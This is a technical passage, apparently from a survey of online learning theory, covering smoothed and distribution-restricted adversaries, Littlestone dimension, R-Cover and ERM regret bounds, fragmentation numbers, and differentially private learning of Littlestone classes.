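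The Littlestone dimension still matters under smoothness, but the infinite L of thresholds on the real line becomes the finite L of thresholds at resolution σ. Rakhlin and colleagues were right that the infinite value is brittle, since any smoothing makes it finite. The regret nevertheless grows with log(1/σ), just as L grows with the logarithm of the number of points in a finite list. An adversary with σ = 2^(−61), about 4 × 10^(−19), can choose among 2⁶¹ cells, which gives L = 61, the same value as for thresholds on double-precision numbers. The lower bound for smooth adversaries follows from applying the worst-case theorem to the right finite class.

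### What a smaller σ costs

For d = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, √(T ln(T/σ)) is about 4,300 when σ = 0.01 and about 5,300 when σ = 0.000001. The extra term ln(T/σ) adds about 18 in the first case and 28 in the second. Letting the adversary concentrate its inputs 10,000 times more tightly therefore raises the bound by less than a quarter.

For thresholds and a uniform base measure, we can give explicit constants. The upper bound on regret comes from running Hedge on a cover whose cell width is proportional to σ, and the lower bound comes from the 1/σ cells.

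| σ | √(T ln(T/σ)) | Regret the adversary can force | Regret Hedge guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,300 | 870 | 2,720 |
| 0.000001 | 5,300 | 1,540 | 3,500 |

The random-walk calculation for adversarial labels gives a corresponding range of about 800 to 1,600 for independent uniform draws. An unrestricted adversary using binary search forces 500,000. So even at σ = 0.000001, a smooth adversary is far closer to independent uniform draws than to the unrestricted adversary.

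### Too many labels

With two labels, smooth online learning and batch learning succeed for exactly the same classes. A similar result holds for predicting real numbers. According to *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* (2025), Adam Block and colleagues proved in 2022 that a class can be learned against a smooth adversary if its fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued rules, is finite.

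When the number of possible labels is unlimited, a class that is learnable in the batch setting may not be learnable online, even with smooth inputs. Raman and colleagues construct a batch-learnable class for which any online learner has regret of at least T/2, even with σ = 1 and uniform inputs. Each rule in the class has a list of distinct points and one bit for each point. At the nth point on the list, the rule's label consists of the whole list and the first n bits. At any other point, the label is the list and a star.

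A batch learner needs to remember only the example whose label has the longest string of bits. That label contains the complete list and all the bits up to that point, so the learner can fill in the remaining bits arbitrarily and still fit the entire sample. If points further down the list were at all likely, a large sample would probably have contained one. A known theorem about this kind of compression guarantees an excess error of order √(ln n / n) after n samples.

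In the online game, the adversary first draws all T inputs at random and uses them as the list. Suppose the inputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, and the adversary's three coin tosses give 1, 0 and 1. The labels in rounds 1, 2 and 3 are then the list paired with 1, 10 and 101. After round 1 the learner knows the list and the first bit, but the label in round 2 also contains the second bit, which is a fresh coin toss. The learner errs with probability at least 1/2 in every round, and the rule with this list and these bits makes no mistakes. Knowing the future inputs after round 1 does not help the learner, because only the bits are still uncertain.

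This adversary chooses its labels after seeing all T inputs. Some earlier work on smooth adversaries lets a label depend only on the inputs drawn so far, and it is an open question whether the two kinds of learning differ under that rule.

The number of labels has to be enormous before the difference matters. With K labels, Raman and colleagues prove regret of at most

12 √(T · G · ln(41TK/σ²))

where G is the graph dimension, an extension of the VC dimension to several labels. For finite K, it is finite exactly when the class is learnable from independent samples. Regret therefore grows more slowly than T as long as ln K does. Their lower bound is log K/(24 log log K), which reaches the order of T when K is about 2^(T log T), a number with thousands of digits for a game of 1,000 rounds.

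For an infinite set of labels, a condition on covers replaces the graph dimension. For every accuracy ε, the average number of rules needed to approximate the class on the sampled inputs must have a bound that doesn't depend on the number of inputs or on which σ-smooth distributions the adversary uses. This condition is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Suppose the class has one rule for each whole number, and that rule gives its number to every input. Any two rules then disagree on every input, so no finite cover exists. Yet L is 1, because one correct label identifies the rule, and a learner can keep its regret to the order of √(T ln T) even when the adversary chooses every input.

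## Smooth inputs with an unknown base measure

The adversary faces the same smoothness limit, but the learner does not know the base measure μ. The regret then grows in proportion to √(1/σ), whereas it depends on 1/σ only through its logarithm when the learner knows μ.

### Why a fixed cover fails

The learner in the previous section needed μ only to choose its cover, but no finite set of thresholds is a good cover for every base measure. A cover is useless, as with the 100 rules spaced 0.01 apart, when all the inputs fall between two neighbouring cuts. If μ is uniform on that gap and the true cut is in the middle, the learner makes 500,000 mistakes on average in a million rounds, while the true threshold makes none. This happens even at σ = 1, where the inputs are independent draws from μ.

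Few learners would know μ in practice. Voitovych and colleagues give as examples text, video and robot movements, where each item depends strongly on earlier ones, and recommendation systems, whose suggestions change what users do next. There is no obvious candidate for μ in these cases. Batch learning doesn't have this problem, because ERM works there without knowledge of the distribution.

*Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2023) considers sources that change over time. Suppose every input comes from one of K distributions, in any order. The average of the K distributions gives any set at least 1/K of the mass that each of them gives it, so the inputs are smooth with σ = 1/K when this average is the base measure. The learner would have to know all K distributions before the first round to know this base measure.

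### ERM on smooth inputs

ERM does not use μ. Block, Rakhlin and Shetty (2024), in *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data*, proved that its total error grows more slowly than T if the labels are well specified, meaning that some rule in H, fixed before play starts, gives the average label of every input. If the rules output real numbers, the labels may include noise that averages to zero. If rules and labels are all 0 or 1, the average label of each input must be 0 or 1, so the labels cannot be noisy and some rule must fit all of them.

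The difficulty is that the adversary's current distribution may differ from its earlier ones, so a rule that fits the past may do badly now. The proof limits how often this can happen. For 0/1 labels, and ignoring logarithms, it runs as follows:

1. Pick a point z and track the density that the adversary's distribution has there, relative to μ. Smoothness keeps it at or below 1/σ.
2. Call round t a surprise at z if the density exceeds K/t times the sum of all earlier densities at z. Each surprise multiplies the sum by at least 1 + K/T. The sum cannot exceed T/σ, so only about T/K rounds can be surprises.
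3. Surprises add at most about T/(Kσ) mistakes, since the density never exceeds 1/σ.
4. In the other rounds, the density is at most K times its past average, so ERM's chance of a mistake is at most K times what it would have been on a typical past distribution. ERM fits all the past inputs, which keeps that past error near d/t. Over all rounds, this adds about Kd mistakes.

Setting K = √(T/(dσ)) makes the two parts equal and gives a total of order √(dT/σ). The 2024 paper states a weaker bound, of order √(dT)/σ. Chen and Yu (2026) give √(dT/σ) as ERM's rate in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*.

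For independent inputs, ERM's mistakes grow like ln T. Block and colleagues show that they can grow much faster for smooth inputs. Suppose μ is uniform between 0 and 1, every label is 1, and ERM returns the smallest cut that fits, which is the rightmost input so far. ERM then errs whenever an input lands to the right of all earlier ones. The adversary draws inputs uniformly from a window of width σ and moves the window slightly to the right after each mistake.

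With σ = 0.01 and steps of 0.0001, each new input has at least a 1% chance of exceeding the previous maximum. The window reaches the right end after 9,900 mistakes, and ERM makes almost all of them within a million rounds.

ERM's mistakes here come from how it chooses among the fitting rules. If it returned the midpoint of the undecided interval instead, it would make at most 28 mistakes, because μ is uniform. For other base measures, no way of choosing among the fitting rules helps.

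### Hiding a binary search in the base measure

Suppose σ = 1/T. Before play starts, the adversary tosses T coins, computes the T inputs of the binary search they determine, and lets μ be uniform on those points. Each point has base mass 1/T, so the adversary may present any of them with certainty. It can therefore run the same binary search as an unrestricted adversary, and every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average. A learner that knew μ would know the list of inputs and could make at most log₂(T + 1) mistakes, which is 19 for a million rounds. Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, were the first to show that learners can do worse without access to μ, using a class of VC dimension 1 and games of at most 1/σ rounds.

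For larger σ, the adversary can mix the search with harmless inputs. Moïse Blanchard uses this strategy in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*. For thresholds, a million rounds and σ = 0.01, it works like this:

1. The adversary tosses coins and works out the first 9,949 inputs of the binary search. The tosses also determine the true cut.
2. The base measure puts 1% of its mass on the left end of the line, where every threshold gives 1, and spreads the rest evenly over the 9,949 search points.
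3. In each round, the adversary presents the next search point with probability q, which is just under 1%, and the left end otherwise. This gives the search point 100 times its base mass, exactly the limit for σ = 0.01.
4. The label of each search point is a coin toss to the learner, which errs on half of them. The search advances in about 9,950 rounds, so the learner makes about 4,950 mistakes.

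A larger q forces mistakes more often but uses more search points, about qT in total, so each has a base mass of only about (1 − σ)/(qT). Smoothness limits q to 1/σ times that mass. The largest possible q is therefore √((1 − σ)/(σT)), which makes the number of mistakes, qT/2, proportional to √(T/σ).

For larger VC dimensions d, Blanchard uses d separate copies of the threshold problem, each with its own binary search, and the adversary picks a copy at random for each search input. The adversary can then force any learner to make at least the smaller of (1/12)·√(dT(1 − σ)/σ) and T/24 expected mistakes, even though a rule in H fits all the labels. ERM is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors, because its upper bound matches this lower bound up to those factors.

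### Covers rebuilt from past inputs

ERM fails when labels are arbitrary. If it breaks ties in a fixed way, an adversary can predict its outputs and make it wrong in every round, as in Thomas Cover's game with two constant rules.

The epoch method of Lazaric and Munos, which runs Hedge on a list with one rule for each labelling of the past inputs, handles arbitrary labels and does not use μ. But its epochs double in length, which gives a smooth adversary time to exploit an outdated list. Suppose a game has 2²⁰ rounds, and the inputs come from the left half of the line for the first 2¹⁹ rounds and from the right half afterwards. If μ is uniform, this adversary is smooth with σ = 1/2. All cuts to the right of the first 2¹⁹ inputs label them identically, so the list contains just one of these cuts. If it is the smallest one, every rule in the list predicts 0 on the right half of the line. If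 every label is 1, the learner errs in all 524,288 rounds of the last epoch.

Shorter epochs solve this because a smooth adversary can move to new regions only a limited number of times. If it puts probability q on a region, that region must have base mass at least qσ, so there can be at most 1/(qσ) disjoint regions of this kind. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can put all its probability on a new region at most 100 times, or 1% of it at most 10,000 times. Blanchard proves a version of this bound for every class of finite VC dimension.

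With K equal epochs, the listed rule that matches the best rule on past inputs differs from it on about 1/(Kσ) of new inputs on average, which adds about T/(Kσ) mistakes. Hedge restarts K times, which adds about √(KdT) to the regret in total. The best K gives regret of order (dT²/σ)^(1/3). For d = 1, T = 1,000,000 and σ = 0.01, this expression is about 46,000, with about 2,200 epochs.

Blanchard's main algorithm, R-Cover, reduces the regret caused by the restarts. It splits the game in half, splits each half again, and so on. In the second half of any stretch, it runs one copy of itself for every labelling that H allows for the inputs of the first half, and combines the copies with a variant of Hedge. Each copy covers the case where the best rule gives that labelling. For thresholds, this is the case where the cut lies between two particular neighbouring inputs.

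Copies that start from the same assumption disagree only on inputs from regions not seen before. This reduces the regret of the Hedge variant, which depends on how much the predictors' losses differ from the learner's rather than on the length of the game. At the level of the recursion with K epochs of T/K rounds each, the copies disagree in a share of about 1/(Kσ) of the rounds, or T/(K²σ) rounds per epoch. The regret is therefore about √(dT/σ)/K per epoch and √(dT/σ) in total, whatever K is. When K is below 1/σ, the share is capped at 1 and the level adds less regret.

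There are about log₂ T levels, so the total has the same order up to logarithms. The splitting can stop at about √(T/(dσ)) epochs, or 10,000 epochs of 100 rounds in the example, because a single rule that fits the assumption is accurate enough by then. R-Cover includes such a rule at every level and uses Hedge to find the best depth, so it doesn't need σ as an input.

For arbitrary labels, R-Cover's regret is at most a constant times (ln T)^2.5 · √(dT/σ). This bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but (ln T)^2.5 is already about 710 for a million rounds. Even if the constant were 1, the bound at σ = 0.01 and d = 1 would fall below T only after about 280 million rounds. Voitovych and colleagues have since obtained regret of order d√(T/σ), again up to logarithms, with a learner that needs much less computation.

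The table compares the leading terms for d = 1 and a million rounds, leaving out constants and, in the last column, logarithms.

| σ | Known μ: √(T ln(T/σ)) | Unknown μ: √(T/σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,300 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4,800 | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 5,300 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the bound for unknown μ equals T, so it guarantees nothing. No learner could have a much better guarantee, because the hidden binary search forces 500,000 mistakes at that σ.

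### The best rule in advance or in hindsight

Oblivious regret is measured against the rule with the fewest expected mistakes, and adaptive regret is measured against the rule that does best on the actual inputs and labels. Adaptive regret is never smaller in expectation, because choosing the rule after the draws can only reduce the benchmark's mistakes. Despite their names, both can be measured against either an oblivious or an adaptive adversary.

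The gap between oblivious and adaptive regret can be as large as T/2. Suppose an unrestricted adversary runs a binary search and tosses a coin for each label during play. Any threshold chosen in advance errs half the time on average, as does the learner, so the oblivious regret is zero. In hindsight, some threshold fits every label, so the adaptive regret over a million rounds is 500,000. If the adversary instead tosses all the coins before play, the threshold that fits is also fixed in advance, and both regrets are 500,000. The lower bound for unknown μ holds under both benchmarks for the same reason.

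For 0/1 labels, R-Cover's guarantee is for adaptive regret. The proof first shows that, with high probability, the learner does well against any single rule fixed in advance. It then applies this to every rule in a finite cover under μ, which exists even though the learner cannot compute it. Finally, it uses the coupling with independent draws to show that each remaining rule seldom disagrees, on the actual inputs, with the cover rule that approximates it.

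### Regression with arbitrary responses

In regression, the labels and the rules' predictions are real numbers. Blanchard extended R-Cover to this case, but only for oblivious regret. The 0/1 proof relies on the sets where two rules disagree, and the VC dimension of this collection of sets is at most about twice that of H. Real-valued rules are usually measured by the fat-shattering dimension instead, which can increase uncontrollably when one rule is subtracted from another. The regression proof therefore uses a single benchmark rule fixed in advance. It gives regret of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithms, if the fat-shattering dimension at precision r is at most d ln(1/r). If the dimension grows like 1/r, the regret is of order T^(3/4)/√σ for long games. Whether a learner could also keep its adaptive regret low remained open.

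Chen and Yu answered this for squared error, with labels between −1 and 1 and classes of finite pseudo-dimension d. The pseudo-dimension is the VC dimension of the regions on or below the rules' graphs. Their learner, Hedge-Cover, does not require μ and has adaptive regret of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors.

The method resembles the copies of SOA with built-in reversals. Each predictor uses the first rule, in some fixed order, that fits its own past answers, rounded to a fine grid, except in a list of rounds where it gives a prescribed answer. For any rule f, some predictor reproduces f exactly, because its list contains the rounds in which the default answer would differ from f's. By the argument for ERM, there are only about √(dT/σ) such rounds on smooth inputs.

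With squared error, Hedge's regret against a predictor with m prescribed answers is of order m ln T. For fixed m, this grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T, because averaging predictions that differ lowers the squared error. With 0/1 mistakes, the regret would grow faster with T, and the same m would give about √(T · √(dT/σ)). For d = 1 this is (T³/σ)^(1/4), the rate that Wu and colleagues had proved for thresholds before R-Cover. For a million rounds and σ = 0.01, it is about 100,000, ten times R-Cover's rate.

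Chen and Yu also prove that regret of order √(d(1/σ − 1)T) is unavoidable for linear predictors with d ≥ 2 coordinates when σ < 1. This is about 14,000 for d = 2, σ = 0.01 and a million rounds. With one coordinate, or with independent inputs, the best regret for linear predictors grows like d ln(1 + T/d), which is about 14 for d = 1 over the same million rounds. If the labels are well specified but noisy, the lower bound for some classes of VC dimension d grows in proportion to the noise level once the noise level exceeds 1, and ERM matches this bound up to logarithms.

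Hedge-Cover needs a weaker form of smoothness than ERM does. The next input must be smooth given the past inputs, but need not be smooth given the past labels as well. Chen and Yu construct a game that meets this weaker condition in which ERM's error grows linearly in T, even though the labels are well specified. If the inputs are also smooth given the past labels, a small change to Blanchard's analysis gives R-Cover adaptive regret of order √(dT/σ) for the same classes. The best adaptive regret is unknown for classes with infinite pseudo-dimension but finite fat-shattering dimension at every precision.

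## Inputs from a restricted family of distributions

A σ-smooth adversary may use only certain distributions. More generally, the adversary can be restricted to any fixed family U of distributions. In each round it picks a distribution from U, an input is drawn from that distribution, and the learner sees the input but not the distribution.

The games in the earlier sections correspond to different choices of the family U. If U contains every distribution, the adversary can choose any input by picking the point mass that puts all its probability on that input. If U contains only one distribution, the inputs are drawn independently from it. If U consists of the σ-smooth distributions for a fixed base measure, the result is the smoothed adversary, which lies between these two extremes.

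Whether a learner can achieve sublinear regret depends on both the hypothesis class H and the family of distributions U. Blanchard and Kpotufe worked out which pairs (H, U) allow it. In February 2026, Blanchard and colleagues identified the families U that allow it for every class of finite VC dimension.

### Trees that branch on regions

A mistake tree branches on the label of one input. That is no use to an adversary whose distributions give every single input probability zero, so Blanchard and Kpotufe replace the input with a region. Each branching point of their tree has a distribution, which may be a mixture of members of U, and each of its two branches has a rule from H. For a fixed ε, the tree must meet two conditions:

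1. The two rules at a branching point disagree with probability at least ε under its distribution.
2. Every rule further down a branch disagrees with that branch's rule with probability at most ε/3 under the same distribution.

The second condition plays the same role as the consistent rule on each path of a mistake tree. It ensures that the labels the adversary has already given stay nearly right, whatever the adversary does later.

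The ε-dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree. When U is unrestricted, the ε-dimension equals L for every ε, because a point mass shrinks the region to one input. When U has one member, the ε-dimension is at most 1. In a deeper tree, two rules on the second level would each lie within ε/3 of the rule above them, so they would disagree with probability at most 2ε/3, but the first condition requires at least ε.

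For a class of finite VC dimension, an oblivious adversary can force oblivious regret of order T exactly when the ε-dimension is infinite for some ε > 0, whether the labels are consistent or arbitrary. Oblivious regret compares the learner with the rule that has the fewest expected mistakes. If the VC dimension is infinite, finite ε-dimension for every ε > 0 is still necessary to rule out regret of order T but no longer sufficient, and Blanchard and Kpotufe left the exact condition open.

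### Levels for an adaptive adversary

An adaptive adversary requires a different measure, defined by a recursion like the one for L. Fix ε and assign each set of labelled inputs a level. The level is at least 0 if some rule in H fits the labels. It is at least k if some distribution in U gives probability at least ε to the inputs x for which adding x with either label gives a set of level at least k − 1. Let k(ε) be the level of the empty set. If U contains every distribution, the level is the Littlestone dimension of the version space.

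Thresholds with a uniform base measure and a σ-smooth adversary show how the levels work. Let w be the width of the undecided interval.

- Level 1 needs w ≥ σε, since otherwise no smooth distribution puts probability ε on the interval.
- Level 2 needs inputs that leave at least σε on both sides, and these inputs must themselves fill a width of σε. So w must be at least 3σε.
- Each further level doubles the required width and adds σε, so level k needs (2^k − 1)σε.

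With σ = 0.01 and ε equal to one millionth, the whole line from 0 to 1 has level 26.

The matching learner is SOA with levels in place of Littlestone dimensions, and it predicts the label that would leave the higher level. If the current level is k, every member of U assigns probability below ε to the inputs on which both labels would keep the level at k. On all other inputs, a mistake lowers the level. The learner therefore makes at most εT + k(ε) mistakes in expectation. In the example, this bound is 27 for a million rounds, compared with 28 from the direct argument for smooth thresholds.

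With arbitrary labels, Hedge over copies with built-in reversals has regret of order εT + √((k(ε) + 1) T ln T). Sublinear regret is possible against adaptive adversaries exactly when k(ε) is finite for every ε, with no assumption about the VC dimension.

For a class of finite VC dimension d and a single distribution, k(ε) is at most of order d ln(2d/ε). A set with probability ε under a σ-smooth distribution has base mass at least σε, so the same bound holds for smooth adversaries with ε replaced by σε. Setting ε = 1/T then gives regret of order √(dT ln T · ln(T/σ)), which has one more factor of ln T under the root than the bound from the coupling argument.

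### Where reacting pays off

Adaptive adversaries can be much stronger than oblivious ones, even for a class of VC dimension 1. Let the inputs be nonempty finite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. Each input list has a rule that gives 1 to that list and all its beginnings, and 0 to every other input. For example, the rule for (0.7, 0.2) gives 1 only to (0.7) and (0.7, 0.2). The VC dimension is at most 1 because no two lists can receive all four pairs of labels. If one list is a beginning of the other, no rule gives 1 to the longer list alone, and if neither is, no rule gives 1 to both. For every list, including the empty one, U contains the distribution of that list with one uniformly random number appended.

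A learner that always answers 0 has no regret against an oblivious adversary restricted to this family. Any particular list appears with probability zero, so every rule behaves like "always 0".

An adaptive adversary starts from the empty list and tosses a fair coin for each label. If the label is 1, the next input extends the list just labelled, and if it is 0, the next input extends the same list as before. For example, the inputs might be (0.7) with label 1, (0.7, 0.4) with label 0 and (0.7, 0.2) with label 1, and the rule for (0.7, 0.2) fits all three. The learner errs half the time on average, while the rule for the last list labelled 1 makes no mistakes.

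The disagreement regions in this example all have probability zero, so the ε-dimension is 0, although k(ε) is infinite. Blanchard and Kpotufe show more generally that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against oblivious adversaries if a smoothness condition holds on disagreement regions alone. Against adaptive adversaries, the condition must also cover other sets.

For ordinary thresholds on a line, the two kinds of adversary succeed with the same families. A learner can handle a family U exactly when, for every ε, finitely many points divide the line so that no distribution in U puts probability more than ε strictly between two neighbouring points. The uniform distributions on intervals of width at least 0.01 satisfy this condition, with points 0.01ε apart. The family of point masses at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on does not, because any finite set of points leaves infinitely many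 of these masses in one gap.

### Linear classifiers from one direction at a time

Linear classifiers with a constant term reduce to the same test. Projecting the inputs onto a direction a turns each x into the number ⟨a, x⟩ and each linear rule with that direction into a threshold. Blanchard and Kpotufe proved that U is learnable for linear classifiers exactly when each of its one-dimensional projections is learnable for thresholds. Again, the same families are learnable against oblivious and adaptive adversaries, though the best rates may differ.

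Suppose the inputs lie in a square of side 1. If U consists of the uniform distributions on discs of radius 0.1, every projection onto a line spreads the probability out, and learning is possible. If U instead contains the uniform distributions on horizontal segments of length 0.1, projecting onto the vertical axis turns each segment into a single height, which the adversary can choose freely. A rule with a horizontal boundary gives the whole segment one label, so the adversary can force T/2 mistakes by binary search on heights, even though each input is random along its segment.

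When some linear rule fits the labels, a single learner succeeds with every learnable U without knowing U. The linear rules consistent with the labels so far all output 0 in one region and all output 1 in another, and the learner predicts the label of the nearer region. On a line, it predicts the label of the nearer end of the interval where these rules disagree.

The learner can make only a limited number of mistakes on inputs at least δ from both regions. Each such input joins one of the regions, so later mistakes of this kind must lie at least δ away from it, and a bounded space has room for only so many of these inputs. The other mistakes fall in a thin slab around the boundary. The projection condition bounds the probability that an input lands in this slab, except for inputs on a single hyperplane, which the proof handles by repeating the argument in fewer dimensions.

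Blanchard and Kpotufe also found such a learner for every class of VC dimension 1. Whether one exists for every class was an open question.

### Generalised smoothness

A family that works for one class may fail for another. Blanchard and colleagues therefore asked which families work for all classes of finite VC dimension. The answer is a relaxed form of smoothness. U is generalised smooth if there are a base measure μ and a function ρ such that every ν in U satisfies

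ν(A) ≤ ρ(μ(A)) for every set A,

where ρ never decreases and ρ(z) tends to 0 as z does. Ordinary σ-smoothness is the case ρ(z) = z/σ.

Suppose the adversary picks a point c between 0 and 1 and the input is c + u², where u is uniform between 0 and 1 and the sum wraps round from 1 to 0. The noise u² is below z with probability √z, so ρ(z) = √z under a uniform base measure. The input distribution is not σ-smooth for any σ > 0, because its density is unbounded near c.

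The test classes in the theorem are threshold-like. Put the inputs in any order, with ties allowed, and let each rule give 1 to everything up to some cut and 0 to everything after it. The following statements about U are equivalent:

1. For every threshold-like class, some learner's error rate tends to zero whenever a rule in the class fits the labels. The speed may depend on the adversary.
2. For every class of finite VC dimension d and every ε > 0, some learner's regret is at most εT once T exceeds a number that depends only on U, ε and d.
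3. U is generalised smooth.

The first statement requires very little, because it has no deadline and allows only consistent labels. The second has a deadline and allows arbitrary labels and adaptive adversaries.

Testing only ordinary thresholds would not be enough. For every number θ between 0 and 1, let U contain a distribution over binary expansions in which the odd-position digits are fair coin tosses and the even-position digits spell θ. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 4⁷ = 16,384 equal intervals, the first 14 digits determine which one a number falls in. Seven of those digits are coin tosses, so no distribution in U gives any of these intervals a probability above 1/128. Finer divisions make this limit arbitrarily small, so ordinary thresholds are learnable. But other threshold-like rules read only the even-position digits and compare the number they spell with a cutoff.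 The adversary can choose θ freely, so it can run a binary search against these rules.

### Replaying binary search on regions

The proof that the first statement implies the third starts from a family that is not generalised smooth. For some ε, such a family has infinitely many disjoint regions, each of which some member gives probability at least ε. The adversary uses the regions as the points of a line:

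1. Match the regions one to one with the rational numbers. For every real cut r, let a rule give 1 to the regions with numbers up to r and 0 elsewhere. These rules form a threshold-like class.
2. Run a binary search on the numbers. For the midpoint c, pick a member of U that gives the region of c probability at least ε/2, and decide on the label that the learner is less likely to answer there.
3. An input may miss its target and land in another region, whose label could give away the final cut. To prevent this, shrink the remaining interval of cuts until the inputs so far land in a region numbered inside it with probability at most ε/8. The labels of all other regions are the same for every remaining cut.

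In each round the learner errs with probability at least ε/4 − ε/8 = ε/8. With ε = 0.1, that is at least 12,500 expected mistakes in a million rounds. The cuts must be allowed to take any real value, even though there are only countably many regions. If the cuts were all rational, the class would be countable, and some learner's error rate would tend to zero.

The opposite construction builds a base measure when the number of regions is limited. Suppose that at most N disjoint regions can each receive probability ε from some member of U. The construction starts with an empty list and adds a member of U whenever some set has probability at least 2ε under that member but total probability at most ε/N under the distributions already listed. Removing the later sets from each earlier one leaves disjoint regions that still have probability at least ε under the corresponding members, so the list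 stops after at most N additions. If μ is the average of the listed distributions, any set with probability at most ε/N² under μ has probability at most 2ε under every member of U. Mixing these averages for ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a single base measure for all accuracies.

A uniform cover of H is a finite list of rules that contains, for each rule in H, one that disagrees with it with probability at most ε under every distribution in U. Blanchard and colleagues show that U is generalised smooth exactly when every class of finite VC dimension has a uniform cover for every ε > 0.

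### Fragmentation numbers

The limit N is the fragmentation number of U at scale ε, which is the largest number of disjoint regions that each have probability at least ε under some distribution in U. It is finite for every ε exactly when U is generalised smooth.

For σ-smooth families, the fragmentation number is at most 1/(σε), the same limit on disjoint regions that made short epochs work when the base measure was unknown. Under a uniform base measure, intervals of width σε reach this limit, up to rounding. The family of point masses on the line has an infinite fragmentation number because each point is a region that can receive probability 1.

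The table also includes the noise 2^(−1/u), with u uniform between 0 and 1, which is far more concentrated near 0 than u². It is below 2^(−100), about 10^(−30), one time in a hundred.

| Family U | Fragmentation number at scale ε | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| one distribution | at most 1/ε | 100 |
| σ-smooth with σ = 0.01 | at most 100/ε | 10,000 |
| any point plus noise u² | at most 1/ε² | 10,000 |
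| any point plus noise 2^(−1/u) | at most 2^(1/ε) for small ε | about 10³⁰ |
| point masses on n points | n | n |
| point masses on the line | infinite | infinite |

Write N(ε) for this number. A learner that knows U can run Hedge on a cover for the base measure constructed above. For every ε, its regret is at most of order

√(dT ln(T · N(ε))) + εT

In the other direction, whenever N(ε) is at least 3d, some class of VC dimension at most d allows an oblivious adversary to force regret of order

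min{ √(εdT ln(N(ε)/d)), εT }

The adversary plays the worst-case game for d separate threshold problems on the regions. Each input lands in the intended region with probability at least ε, so about εT rounds count.

For σ-smooth families, setting ε = 1/T in the upper bound gives order √(dT ln(T/σ)), and setting ε = 1 in the lower bound gives order √(dT ln(1/(dσ))). Both match the bounds for a known base measure. For the noise u², with d = 1 and a million rounds, the upper bound is about 6,400, ignoring constants.

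The two bounds can be far apart, as they are for the noise 2^(−1/u). Here the logarithm of N(ε) is proportional to 1/ε, so the upper bound is of order √(T/ε) + εT. This is smallest when ε is about T^(−1/3), where it is of order T^(2/3). In the lower bound, the factor ε cancels the 1/ε, which leaves order √T. For a million rounds, the lower bound is about 830 and the upper bound about 17,000, ignoring constant factors.

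A learner that does not know U can use ERM if the labels are consistent and R-Cover if they are arbitrary. Blanchard and colleagues carry over the guarantees for smooth inputs by blanking out some of the inputs. Fix a small base mass z. Wherever the density of the adversary's distribution exceeds ρ(z)/z, the analysis replaces the input with a blank symbol on which all rules agree. This happens with probability at most ρ(z) per round, and the remaining sequence is σ-smooth with σ = z/(2ρ(z)). Up to logarithms, ERM then makes at most about

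√(dT · ρ(z)/z) + ρ(z)T

mistakes, for the best choice of z. For the noise u², this is of order T^(2/3), where a learner that knows U has order √T up to logarithms. For the noise 2^(−1/u), it is only of order T/ln T, and the bound for R-Cover, which has extra logarithmic factors, guarantees nothing. Ignorance of U costs a power of N(ε), whereas a learner that knows U pays only its logarithm.

### Learning from private data

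The same classes and families of distributions also appear in private batch learning, where no adversary chooses the inputs. A learner receives m independent labelled examples, each belonging to a different person, and publishes a rule that should reveal almost nothing about any one person. A threshold learner that publishes the midpoint between the rightmost input labelled 1 and the leftmost input labelled 0 violates this requirement, because anyone who knows one of these inputs can work out the other.

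Differential privacy makes the requirement precise. A randomised learner is (α, β)-private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible outputs,

P(output on S is in E) ≤ e^α · P(output on S′ is in E) + β

With α = 0.1, changing one person's data raises the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5% of its original value, plus β, which is normally much smaller than 1/m. Privacy is pure if β = 0 and approximate otherwise.

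For a finite list of N rules, the exponential mechanism gives pure privacy by picking each rule with probability proportional to e^(αq/2), where q is the number of examples the rule labels correctly. Changing one example changes each q by at most 1, so each rule's weight and the total weight each change by a factor of at most e^(α/2). With probability at least 95%, the chosen rule makes at most (2/α) ln(20N) more mistakes on the sample than the best rule. For 1,000 rules and α = 0.1, this is 198 extra mistakes, or 1% of a sample of 19,800.

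An infinite class can be learned from independent inputs with approximate privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension L is finite, which is also the condition for learning from adversarial inputs without privacy. Alon, Livni and colleagues proved that finite L is necessary by using chains of thresholds. A private learner for a chain of length K needs at least order log* K examples, where log* K is the number of times one must take the logarithm of K before the result is at most 1. This number grows very slowly (with base-2 logarithms, it is 5 for K = 2^65,536), but it has no upper limit. A class with infinite L contains chains of every length, so no fixed number of examples is enough to learn it privately. Bun, Livni and Moran proved that finite L is sufficient.

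Their first bound on the number of examples was doubly exponential in L. Later work lowered it to about L⁶ in 2021 and then to about L⁵, according to *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, October 2026), which reduced it to order L ln L for fixed accuracy and privacy. For thresholds in double precision, where L = 61, L⁶, L⁵ and L ln L are about 5 × 10¹⁰, 8 × 10⁸ and 250, ignoring constants.

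Their learner adapts the exponential mechanism to lists of candidates that depend on the data. A candidate may exist only because of one example, and publishing it would then expose that example. Suppose each rule gives 1 to the points of a linear subspace. The candidates are the subspaces spanned by some of the inputs labelled 1, and the mechanism adds a bonus to a subspace's score for each dimension it lacks. If deleting one example would eliminate a candidate, the other examples in it span a smaller candidate. The smaller candidate scores one point lower before the bonus, but the bonus makes it 8/β times as likely to be chosen. The total probability of outputs that depend on one example is therefore tiny, at most β. For general classes, Moran and Yan replace the number of missing dimensions with a rank they construct, which takes values from 0 to L.

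Some classes have d = L and need order L examples even without privacy, so a bound in terms of L alone cannot improve by more than the logarithm. The best lower bound that holds for every class is only of order d + log* L. It is open whether a number of examples polynomial in d and log* L is enough for every class.

Privacy costs more when the learner works online. Sanyal (2026), in *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes*, studied a learner that publishes its whole rule before every round, against an oblivious adversary with consistent labels. SOA makes at most L mistakes in this game without privacy. For every finite L ≥ 2 and long enough games, Sanyal proved that an adversary can force a private learner to make at least order

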